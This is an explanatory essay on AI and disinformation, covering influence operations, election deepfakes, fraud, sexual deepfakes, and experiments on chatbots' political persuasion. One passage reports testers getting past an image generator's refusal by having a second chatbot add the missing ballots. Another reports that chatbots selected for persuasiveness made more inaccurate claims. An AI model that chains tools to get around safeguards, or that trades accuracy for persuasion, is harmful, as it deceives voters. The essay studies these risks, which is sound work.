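This is better evidence than a cost model because it comes from a real operation, but it concerns one site, and other things may have changed there in September 2023. It also does not fit Musser's comparison, because the operators had been copying and pasting, which is about as cheap as using a language model, rather than paying writers $0.36 a post. AI gave them original wording and control over tone.

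Most of the extra articles were filler that made the site look like a working newspaper, so that readers would trust the dozen or more invented stories it existed to spread. One falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues describe these invented stories as carefully crafted, and more filler does not necessarily mean more of them.

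Goldstein and colleagues had forecast several changes, and one of them, greater scale, appeared clearly at DC Weekly. As the researchers had also expected, the articles became harder to trace by searching for copied sentences, but stray notes from the model exposed the operators in a new way. The rewritten articles were no more persuasive than the copied ones, which English-speaking journalists had originally written.

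### What OpenAI found in 2026

OpenAI's reports cover many more operations, though in less detail. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts from China that criticised American data centres and tariffs, and found no sign that the campaign had spread much beyond its own activity. In August the company banned Russian accounts that promoted a fake institute of experts in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the institute's website were copied from elsewhere online. OpenAI's models had not generated the site's content.

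The two campaigns that OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026 were more successful. OpenAI rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6, and few get above 2, but it gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western*).

Russian operators ran a sham think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The local staff they hired, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, wrote most of the centre's material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT chiefly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to make campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

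They did use AI for some of their fakes, including forged leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they circulated a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it. The recording is a better example of what AI adds than the think tank, because it took few people to make and reached a worried public within days.

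The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles about the war between the United States and Iran to small and medium-sized publications. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that about a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of these articles, including one outlet with almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to help polish the articles and write the pitches to editors. They also used it to produce batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which hardly anyone responded to.

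The comments are the kind of content Musser modelled, short posts produced in bulk at almost no cost. The articles spread further because real publications distributed them, but the operators needed a few pieces good enough to satisfy an editor. The forecast that AI would help propagandists who write in a foreign language looks right here. OpenAI judged that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with some of the work made easier.

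However, OpenAI's reports will not include propagandists who run open models on their own computers, which, by Musser's figures, is cheaper for all but small campaigns. The reports may therefore overrepresent propagandists who are careless or use older methods. The impact ratings also measure how far a story travelled, not whether anyone believed it.

### Fake election pictures on request

For people without state backing, the price of disinformation depends largely on what public chatbots will produce. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of this that the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. When the researchers put false claims about rigged machines and illegal voting to six chatbots in writing, all six refused to endorse them, even under pressure.

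When the researchers asked for pictures, video and audio instead, every tool they tested produced convincing fakes, including one of a person stuffing a pile of ballots into a drop box and one of a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some tools made most of what the researchers asked for but left out the incriminating detail. The image generator Runway, for instance, replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary post. The researchers then gave that picture to Google's Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, which it did.

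In Musser's terms, a refusal lowers p, the share of usable output, but only for people who stay with one tool. The Runway picture shows how easily people can combine two.

The Brennan Center repeated the image tests in October. Among the companies behind the six generators, Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake*, found real improvement only at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered requests about election fraud with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled.

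Even the improvement at OpenAI is doubtful. Later that month NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator had produced pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80 per cent of cases. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked for pictures of candidates, whereas the Brennan Center asked about ballots and officials. The two results may both be right, since a safeguard that covers ballot boxes may not cover politicians.

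Neither organisation compared the chatbots with a human forger, who could have made the memo or the ballot picture in Photoshop twenty years ago. AI now lets beginners make such fakes too, as it does with faked sexual images.

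## Has cheaper disinformation deceived more people or changed elections?

Hinton was right that convincing fakes would become cheap to make, but there is much less evidence that they have swayed elections, as he feared. Nobody has shown that AI-made falsehoods decided a national election, though existing studies could easily have missed a small effect. The evidence of harm from fraud and faked sexual images is stronger, and these can ruin a victim's life even if they don't persuade many people.

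### The argument from demand

Later in 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier, who study media and persuasion, quoted Hinton's New York Times interview in *Misinformation reloaded?* and argued that fears like his were overblown. They accepted that AI could increase the supply of misinformation, but they did not expect people to read much more of it.

False stories were already plentiful and free, they pointed out, and the average internet user still read very few. A small group of very active users, who typically distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views, reads most of them. These readers easily find material because they care less about a story's details than about the broad narrative it supports. Conspiracy theories are similarly easy to find online in any country, but they are more popular where corruption is worse. If this is right, the consumption of misinformation is limited by how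 many people want it and how much time they have.

Simon, Altay and Mercier also did not expect better fakes to make much difference. Forgers have had Photoshop for decades but often make crude fakes anyway, perhaps because a polished picture can look less authentic. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes. Deepfakes were giving fact-checkers less trouble than crude edits and real pictures in false contexts, such as an old photograph of a riot with a new caption.

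The remaining worry was that AI would tailor falsehoods to each reader. That requires a message for each person and a way to deliver it, and a language model supplies only the message. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had already argued that the main obstacle is the cost of reaching people, not of creating content. The Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed in 2026 fits this argument, since its articles spread through real publications while its mass-produced comments got almost no replies. Studies of political advertisements matched to voters' personalities had also found small effects at best. Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility that chatbots would befriend people and then mislead them, which they considered speculative in 2023.

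### Where "20 to 100 times" comes from

AI can help honest journalists as well as forgers. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that, to favour misinformation on balance, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content.

This does not mean that lies would have to become 20 times as attractive as the truth. The figure reflects how rare misinformation is in what people read, and a simple model reproduces it. Let m be the share of misinformation in a person's reading. Suppose AI makes people more likely to believe a reliable item by an amount r, and more likely to believe a false one by an amount f. The gain in true beliefs is (1 − m)r and the gain in false beliefs is mf. The two are equal when

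f / r = (1 − m) / m

If 5 per cent of what people read is false, reliable items outnumber false ones by 19 to 1, and if 1 per cent is false, the ratio is 99 to 1. At 5 per cent, someone who reads 1,000 items sees 950 reliable ones and 50 false ones. If AI makes this reader one percentage point more likely to believe each reliable item, the reader accepts 9.5 more true items on average. To add as many false beliefs, the reader would have to become 19 points more likely to believe each false item.

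The estimate is a good answer to the idea that AI will overwhelm the average person with lies, but few of the worst-affected people resemble that average. For a reader whose material is half false, the ratio is 1, so AI would only have to help liars slightly more than it helps journalists. The estimate also assumes that AI makes reliable news more appealing. If it doesn't, any improvement in falsehoods would shift the balance toward them.

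The model also counts all beliefs equally. A false report that a polling station has closed can keep someone from voting, and believing one more true story about football does not make up for that. People deceived by AI-made lies have suffered an additional harm relative to the human baseline, even if AI has informed a larger number of others.

### Limits of the argument

Simon, Altay and Mercier admitted that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with competitive media. They could not rule out that AI would have a worse effect elsewhere, although they thought its benefits might also be larger there. They attributed much of the rarity of misinformation to journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals, so their argument is weaker where those people are few or under pressure.

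Their evidence mostly predates generative AI, and at least one of their premises is out of date. They doubted that language models could personalise messages well, partly because the models had no direct information about their users, but chatbots now commonly remember earlier conversations.

Demand for false stories can also jump in an emergency, when people badly want information that reliable sources do not have yet. The fake recording about a water cut in La Paz met that kind of demand. The demand argument works best for partisan stories, where a new lie mostly replaces an old one that served the same readers. It works less well for rumours about something that has just happened, because there are no old lies to compete with and the first forger to publish has an advantage.

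### The elections of 2024

Nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote in the 2023–2024 election cycle. Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI had mattered much less in those elections than people had predicted. In their view, familiar influences overshadowed it, including politicians' own willingness to lie.

They argue partly that votes are hard to change by any means. Candidates, parties and interest groups spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 US election cycle, but studies of such campaigns usually find small effects or none. One analysis they cite combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, and found an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, removing political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election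 changed neither turnout nor what participants thought of the candidates. An eight-month advertising campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters affected turnout only slightly.

People can also change their minds about a fact without changing their vote. Simon and Altay note that corrections from fact-checkers reliably reduce false beliefs but hardly affect how people feel about a candidate. A deepfake that convinces viewers may have just as little effect on how they vote.

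These studies tested human-written messages, so their results apply to AI only if AI-made messages work in much the same way. The DC Weekly experiment suggests that they did in 2023, since the site's AI-rewritten articles were no more persuasive than the copied ones. Simon and Altay also limited their conclusions to broadly democratic systems.

In late 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes from around the world that the magazine WIRED had catalogued. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. For each of the others, they estimated that producing something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They concluded that political misinformation was not mainly an AI problem.

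Their review shows that people could have made nearly all of these fakes without AI. But it covers only fakes that journalists noticed, and it did not measure whether anyone believed them. A few hundred dollars can also be an obstacle to an amateur. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received phone calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Poynter (2024) reported that the street magician who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and $1. The potential penalties were far greater than the production cost, since the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

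Precautions may partly explain the lack of visible damage from AI disinformation in 2024. According to PolitiFact, sixteen US states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, many of which required a disclaimer on synthetic media. If such measures discouraged some forgers, 2024 is weaker evidence of what would happen without them.

Some of the most striking uses of AI deceived nobody. Michigan Public reported that the Indonesian party Golkar used AI to make a video of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. Everyone knew he was dead. Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, won the presidency soon afterwards, but he was popular and backed by large parties, so he could have won without the video.

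### Romania's annulled election

Romania is the most serious contrary case. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with single-figure support in most polls, led the first round of the presidential election with about 23 per cent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court annulled the election two days before the run-off was due.

Intelligence documents that the president had declassified that week described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. They also described payments of about $381,000 from one TikTok user to influencers who promoted Georgescu. The court listed the undisclosed use of digital technology and artificial intelligence among the violations, but it did not identify any AI-made fake that had changed votes or estimate how many votes the campaign had changed.

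The documents mostly describe how videos were distributed. Coordinated accounts and paid influencers promoted videos of a real candidate until TikTok's recommendation system showed them to millions of people. AI could have helped run the accounts, but the documents do not establish that it did. Responsibility is also disputed. The authorities pointed to Russia, but Romanian journalists later reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns, apparently for other purposes. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone.

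Romania is therefore weak evidence that AI changed an election, but is still a problem for the argument from demand. Many of Georgescu's viewers had not looked for him, and a platform's algorithm showed him to them. If an operator can manipulate an algorithm in this way, existing demand for a message does not limit how many people see it. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about distribution holds up better, because the money in Romania paid for distribution. AI would become much more dangerous if it made distribution cheap too, for example by running thousands of believable accounts without staff.

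Slovakia offers clearer evidence that AI was used but weaker evidence that it affected the election. Two days before the parliamentary vote in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the election. His party lost by about five percentage points, which is a large gap for one recording to have caused, and nobody knows how many voters heard it.

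### The US midterms of 2026

Two years later, American campaigns were using AI openly. In *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, counted 164 AI-made advertisements by early September, compared with 33 in May. Spending on them had risen from about $20 million to just under $80 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that by 11 October the group had found 220, with spending of more than $137 million. It had detected less than $50,000 in spending on such advertisements in the 2024 campaigns.

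After the election, the figure for campaign spending on promoting AI-generated advertisements was $187 million. Deck (2026) reported it in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, citing the journalism institute Poynter, and added that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the advertisements. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put all advertising for the cycle at over $7 billion by late October, so AI-generated advertisements accounted for less than 3 per cent of spending.

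This spending illustrates the distribution bottleneck, because nearly all of it went on showing the advertisements rather than making them. As of the October count, the average was about $620,000 per advertisement. A campaign that replaces a film crew with AI saves a little on production but pays the same for airtime.

The count is a poor measure of disinformation. The Wesleyan Media Project looked for disclaimers, news reports and pictures that its staff recognised as AI-made. It calls the result an undercount because many uses of AI leave no trace. But the count also includes harmless uses, such as a generated handshake in place of stock footage. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) noted that some of the year's AI advertisements were cartoonish and hardly deceptive.

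Other advertisements did show opponents saying things they had not said. In the Texas Senate race, an advertisement for the Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated version of the Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender. Talarico said that such deepfakes were misleading and that he had tried to ban them. According to Rogelberg, more than 70 per cent of the advertisements in the October count carried no notice that they used AI.

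Talarico won, despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), published by NPR. Javaid also reported that Republicans had suffered heavy losses at every level. Republicans had bought nine-tenths of the AI-made advertisements, so their losses suggest that the advertisements were not very effective.

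But the result does not show that the deepfakes had no effect. The president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, and nobody knows how many votes Talarico would have won without the deepfakes. They may have taken some votes from him even though he won. They may also have helped Republicans avoid worse losses, or lost them votes by annoying people. The deepfakes should be compared with the ordinary attack advertisements that the same money would otherwise have bought, but an election result does not make that comparison possible.

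Even a well-designed study would struggle to find a small effect. Suppose an advertisement changes the votes of 0.3 per cent of the people who see it, which could decide a very close race. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, ten times as large. An experimenter could show the advertisement to one random group and not to another, and then compare their votes. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

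n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share who would vote for the candidate anyway and d is the difference to be detected. With p at 50 per cent and d at 0.3 percentage points, n is about 440,000. With fewer people, the experimenter would probably find nothing even though the effect was real. This is why the study of 2 million voters could detect a slight change in turnout that smaller ones would have missed.

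The evidence so far makes a large effect unlikely, because a swing of five or ten points caused by deepfakes would have been hard to miss. It does not rule out small effects, which matter mainly in close races. In 2000, for example, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), written after the midterms, summarises what researchers discussed at Georgetown University just before the vote. They had more to report about chatbots than about advertising. Only 8 per cent of American adults said they had asked a chatbot for information about the election. About 92 to 95 per cent of chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate, with worse results in Spanish. An error rate of 5 to 8 per cent is high for a question such as whether someone is eligible to vote, though few people seem to have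 been exposed to these errors. Because the researchers met before the result, they could not judge whether AI had changed it.

Disinformation may also have effects that vote counts do not capture. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that people may keep disliking a public figure after seeing a fake of them, even if they recognised it as fake. If she is right, a disclaimer would not remove all the damage. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that candidates may have to spend time correcting falsehoods instead of explaining their policies.

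Campaigns may get better at using AI in advertisements. Republican strategists told Javaid that they were still learning how and had much left to try. Javaid (2026) adds in *Postmortem of AI ads* that the data AI companies gathered during the campaign will help target future advertisements to very narrow audiences. Better targeting would make it cheaper to reach the right voters, but earlier research gives little reason to think those voters would be much easier to persuade.

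### The liar's dividend

Fakes can do harm even when nobody believes them, because they make it easier to deny the truth. A politician caught on tape can say the tape is a deepfake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend.

Several American politicians dismissed unfavorable evidence as AI-generated in 2024. Poynter reported that Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had generated a montage of his own gaffes and a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters. Mark Robinson, the lieutenant governor of North Carolina, blamed AI after CNN reported on offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum. An expert told a local television station that what Robinson described would be "nearly impossible".

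Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether such denials work, and published the results in the *American Political Science Review*. Participants learned of a real scandal and then of a response that the researchers had invented for the politician. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing, and this held for voters of different parties. The claim worked against written reports but largely failed against video. It did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

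The result for video is reassuring but may not last. The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video was widely available, and people who have since seen many fake videos may be more willing to believe that a real one is fake. The participants also saw a single denial, without journalists challenging it or allies repeating it, and such responses could weaken or strengthen the effect.

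Simon, Altay and Mercier accept that the tactic can have some effect but deny that it depends on AI. By 2017 Trump was questioning the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape, a genuine 2005 recording in which he boasted about groping women. They think a denial succeeds mainly when the audience already trusts the person making it. That is probably true of committed supporters. But for people without a strong loyalty, a denial has to be plausible, and it becomes more plausible when they know that a convincing fake takes minutes to make.

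Ahmed writes that most of the chatbots in the Brennan Center's 2026 tests could not recognise AI-generated pictures, audio or video, even material they had made themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a damaging recording is real may therefore get a useless answer.

The law professor Nathaniel Persily told Axios that he worries more about people dismissing real evidence than about them being duped by fakes. In the same article, the political scientist Sarah Kreps says that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume that content is fake until proven otherwise. This is close to what Hinton feared in 2023, with people losing track of what is true because they had stopped believing things, not because they believed lies. One expert told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that something similar had already happened in 2024, when "people just started to give up".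 That is an impression, not a measurement, and the experiments by Schiff and colleagues found no such loss of trust in the media.

### Fraud and faked sexual images

Fraud and faked sexual images can do harm without a mass audience, so the arguments about demand and attention do not apply to them. Simon, Altay and Mercier themselves worried that alarm about misinformation could overshadow scams, identity theft and pornography made without consent.

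In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. The fraudsters had to deceive only one person, for the length of a meeting. Other fraudsters clone a relative's voice from a short recording and telephone the family to ask for money.

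The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of $16.6 billion for 2024 and almost $21 billion for 2025. About 22,000 of the 2025 complaints involved AI, with losses of nearly $900 million, or about 4 per cent of that year's losses.

That 4 per cent could be too low or too high. Many victims never report a fraud, and those who do may not know that AI wrote the messages or produced the voice. But a complaint may count as involving AI only because the fraudster was selling shares in a fake AI company. The figure also doesn't measure the harm AI caused, because some of these victims would have lost their money to an ordinary phone call. Total losses rose by more than $4 billion in a year, several times the amount linked to AI, so either most of the increase had other causes or victims don't recognise most of the AI used against them.

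Faked sexual images can do harm without deceiving anyone. A girl whose classmates share such an image of her suffers even if they all know it is fake. Neither better detection nor Hinton's remedy of verifying genuine recordings would help her much.

The available figures for this harm mostly concern children. In early 2026 UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The surveys relied on children's own reports, so they missed children who never found out. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Its analysts can count only what they find, but a change in their methods is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

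The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports from American technology companies, received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found known abuse images while checking training data for its AI models. Those images show real children being abused, but the reports are not evidence that people used AI to make a million new images.

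## How well do chatbots persuade when they argue only one side?

In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier could still set aside persuasion by chatbots as speculative, but researchers have since tested it. In conversation, a chatbot that argues for only one side usually shifts a person's opinion by several points on a 100-point scale, more than skilled human persuaders do in the same setting. Most of that shift disappears within months, and it depends on people agreeing to have the conversation.

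### Messages and conversations

Leaflets, television advertisements and social media posts are broadcast messages. Their writers have to guess what their audience doubts, and cannot reply if the guess is wrong. In a conversation, the persuader hears each objection and can answer it. A voter who thinks that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs gets evidence about jobs, and then an answer to their next doubt. Most of the research that found small effects of political advertising tested broadcast messages, so it may underestimate how persuasive a conversation can be.

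*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) found that a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved people about 10.5 points towards the model's position, while a 200-word message written by the same model moved readers 6.9 points. A smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), had found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The *Science* result deserves more weight because its sample was very large and it held for two different models.

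Even so, the short text was about two-thirds as persuasive as the conversation. Real leaflets and advertisements are far less persuasive than that, probably because most people ignore them, whereas survey participants read what researchers show them. Much of the gap between these experiments and ordinary campaigning is therefore due to attention rather than conversation.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

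The *Science* paper covers three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated their agreement again. The effect is the difference between this group's average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A ten-point effect could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that a fifth of them moved fifty and the rest did not move, so it does not show what percentage of people changed sides.

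The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies at random. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that psychologists have recommended, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the bare instruction. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion.

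Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people had feared most, added only about 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5 points, even when the researchers trained models on participants' age, politics and stated reasons. Model size mattered more, as models trained with ten times as much computing were about 1.6 points more persuasive.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the finding about tailoring. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent by 81 per cent, compared with a human opponent who lacked them. This means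 GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. Without the facts, its advantage was small enough to be due to chance, and the facts did not help human debaters.

The two results may be compatible. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not present much evidence, and choosing the right argument may have mattered more. Their estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 26 to 161 per cent. Participants tended to become more convinced of the side they were assigned to defend, except in debates with a well-informed GPT-4, so part of its success lay in preventing that shift. The much larger *Science* study is the better guide to ordinary conversations with chatbots.

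### Voters in three countries

People may change their opinion of a policy more easily than their choice of president. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change that choice. About two months before the 2024 US election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The chatbot had information about which candidate each participant preferred, and instructions to stay polite and use facts.

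Waldron (2026) reported for Cornell University, in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. That was about four times the effect of conventional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Likely Harris voters moved 1.5 points towards Trump, she reported. In Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, Czarnek gave a figure of 2.3 points for conversations about policy. About a third of the overall effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

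The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, and the chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. The shift was even larger among some 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The likely reason is that Americans had heard about Trump for nine years and had little left to learn, while few people had a settled view on psychedelics. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade.

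When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots not to cite facts, the persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland. This is stronger evidence that facts help persuade than the correlation with the number of claims, because the researchers changed the instruction themselves.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares chatbots with campaign advertisements. In one part of the experiment, some participants watched a person argue for 30 to 60 seconds that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, while others discussed the question with a chatbot. The chatbots were more persuasive, but participants also spent more time with them.

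### More claims, fewer true ones

Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims from the *Science* experiments, using a model with web search whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. They rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, but the share fell when they pushed the models to be more persuasive. For example, when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

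The researchers also tuned models specifically to persuade. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models, which had been 7.3 points, and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Nobody had asked for falsehoods, but the procedure selected replies for their predicted effect on opinion, regardless of accuracy.

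The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and tuning would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot in the study made 5.6, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

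The chatbots' false claims do not seem to be what makes them persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Nature* and the *Science* papers, told Scientific American that a model runs out of accurate evidence and then starts "grasping at straws". If he is right, a campaign with plenty of true evidence could use a persuasive chatbot without losing much accuracy, and accuracy would suffer most where the case is weak.

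In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the right-leaning candidate, even though they had instructions to stick to facts. Co-author Gordon Pennycook noted that this resembles social media, where users on the right share more inaccurate information. The models may have learned the pattern from what people wrote.

### Chatbots against human experts

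None of this shows that chatbots persuade better than people, and the acceleration argument depends on that comparison. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made the comparison in four experiments with 6,923 participants, run between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants exchanged text messages about British policy issues with either an AI model or a person, and the researchers did not tell them which.

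Some of the human persuaders were very good. The 87 tournament winners were the best of 1,154 online workers who had competed over three weeks. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

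| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent in the human groups.

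The last row of the table covers 43 debaters who came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but the gain in persuasion was small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also tested the AI when it was limited to human length and speed. The debaters had needed about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the AI's claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters.

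This is some of the best evidence for the acceleration argument in any area of AI harm. At human speed the AI was about as persuasive as a very good debater, and its advantage came from arguing faster. However, the experiment did not separate speed from length, and it may overstate the AI's advantage because human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers. A campaign office with a good file of arguments might reduce that advantage. The result also concerns strangers exchanging text, which is very different from Hinton's fear of an AI that could talk people out of switching it off.

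Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. They were about as likely to think their partner had made things up when few of the partner's claims were inaccurate as when many were. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so replacing a human campaigner with a chatbot could leave voters better or worse informed.

### From opinions to actions

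Survey answers are easy to change, so the researchers also tested behaviour. In the last of the four experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. AI increased donations by an average of 21 pence compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by about 7 pence.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

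In these experiments, presenting facts about the issue changed opinions most but increased signing least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 percentage points. A mixture of all the techniques, including emotional appeals and help with planning the next step, increased it by 23.7 points. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. A party could therefore use such chatbots to get its own supporters to act without changing anyone's mind. But signing takes only a minute, and nobody has shown that a chatbot can raise turnout by nearly as much.

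### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

A chatbot that argues only one side can do good when that side is right. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

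The format probably mattered here. People who believe that the US government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001 often know a great deal about steel beams and demolition. A general article about conspiracy theories does not answer their particular points, but a model trained on the engineering reports can. Waldron reports that Rand, Pennycook and colleagues later found that such arguments also worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert. The arguments themselves, rather than a belief that machines are impartial, seem to have persuaded people.

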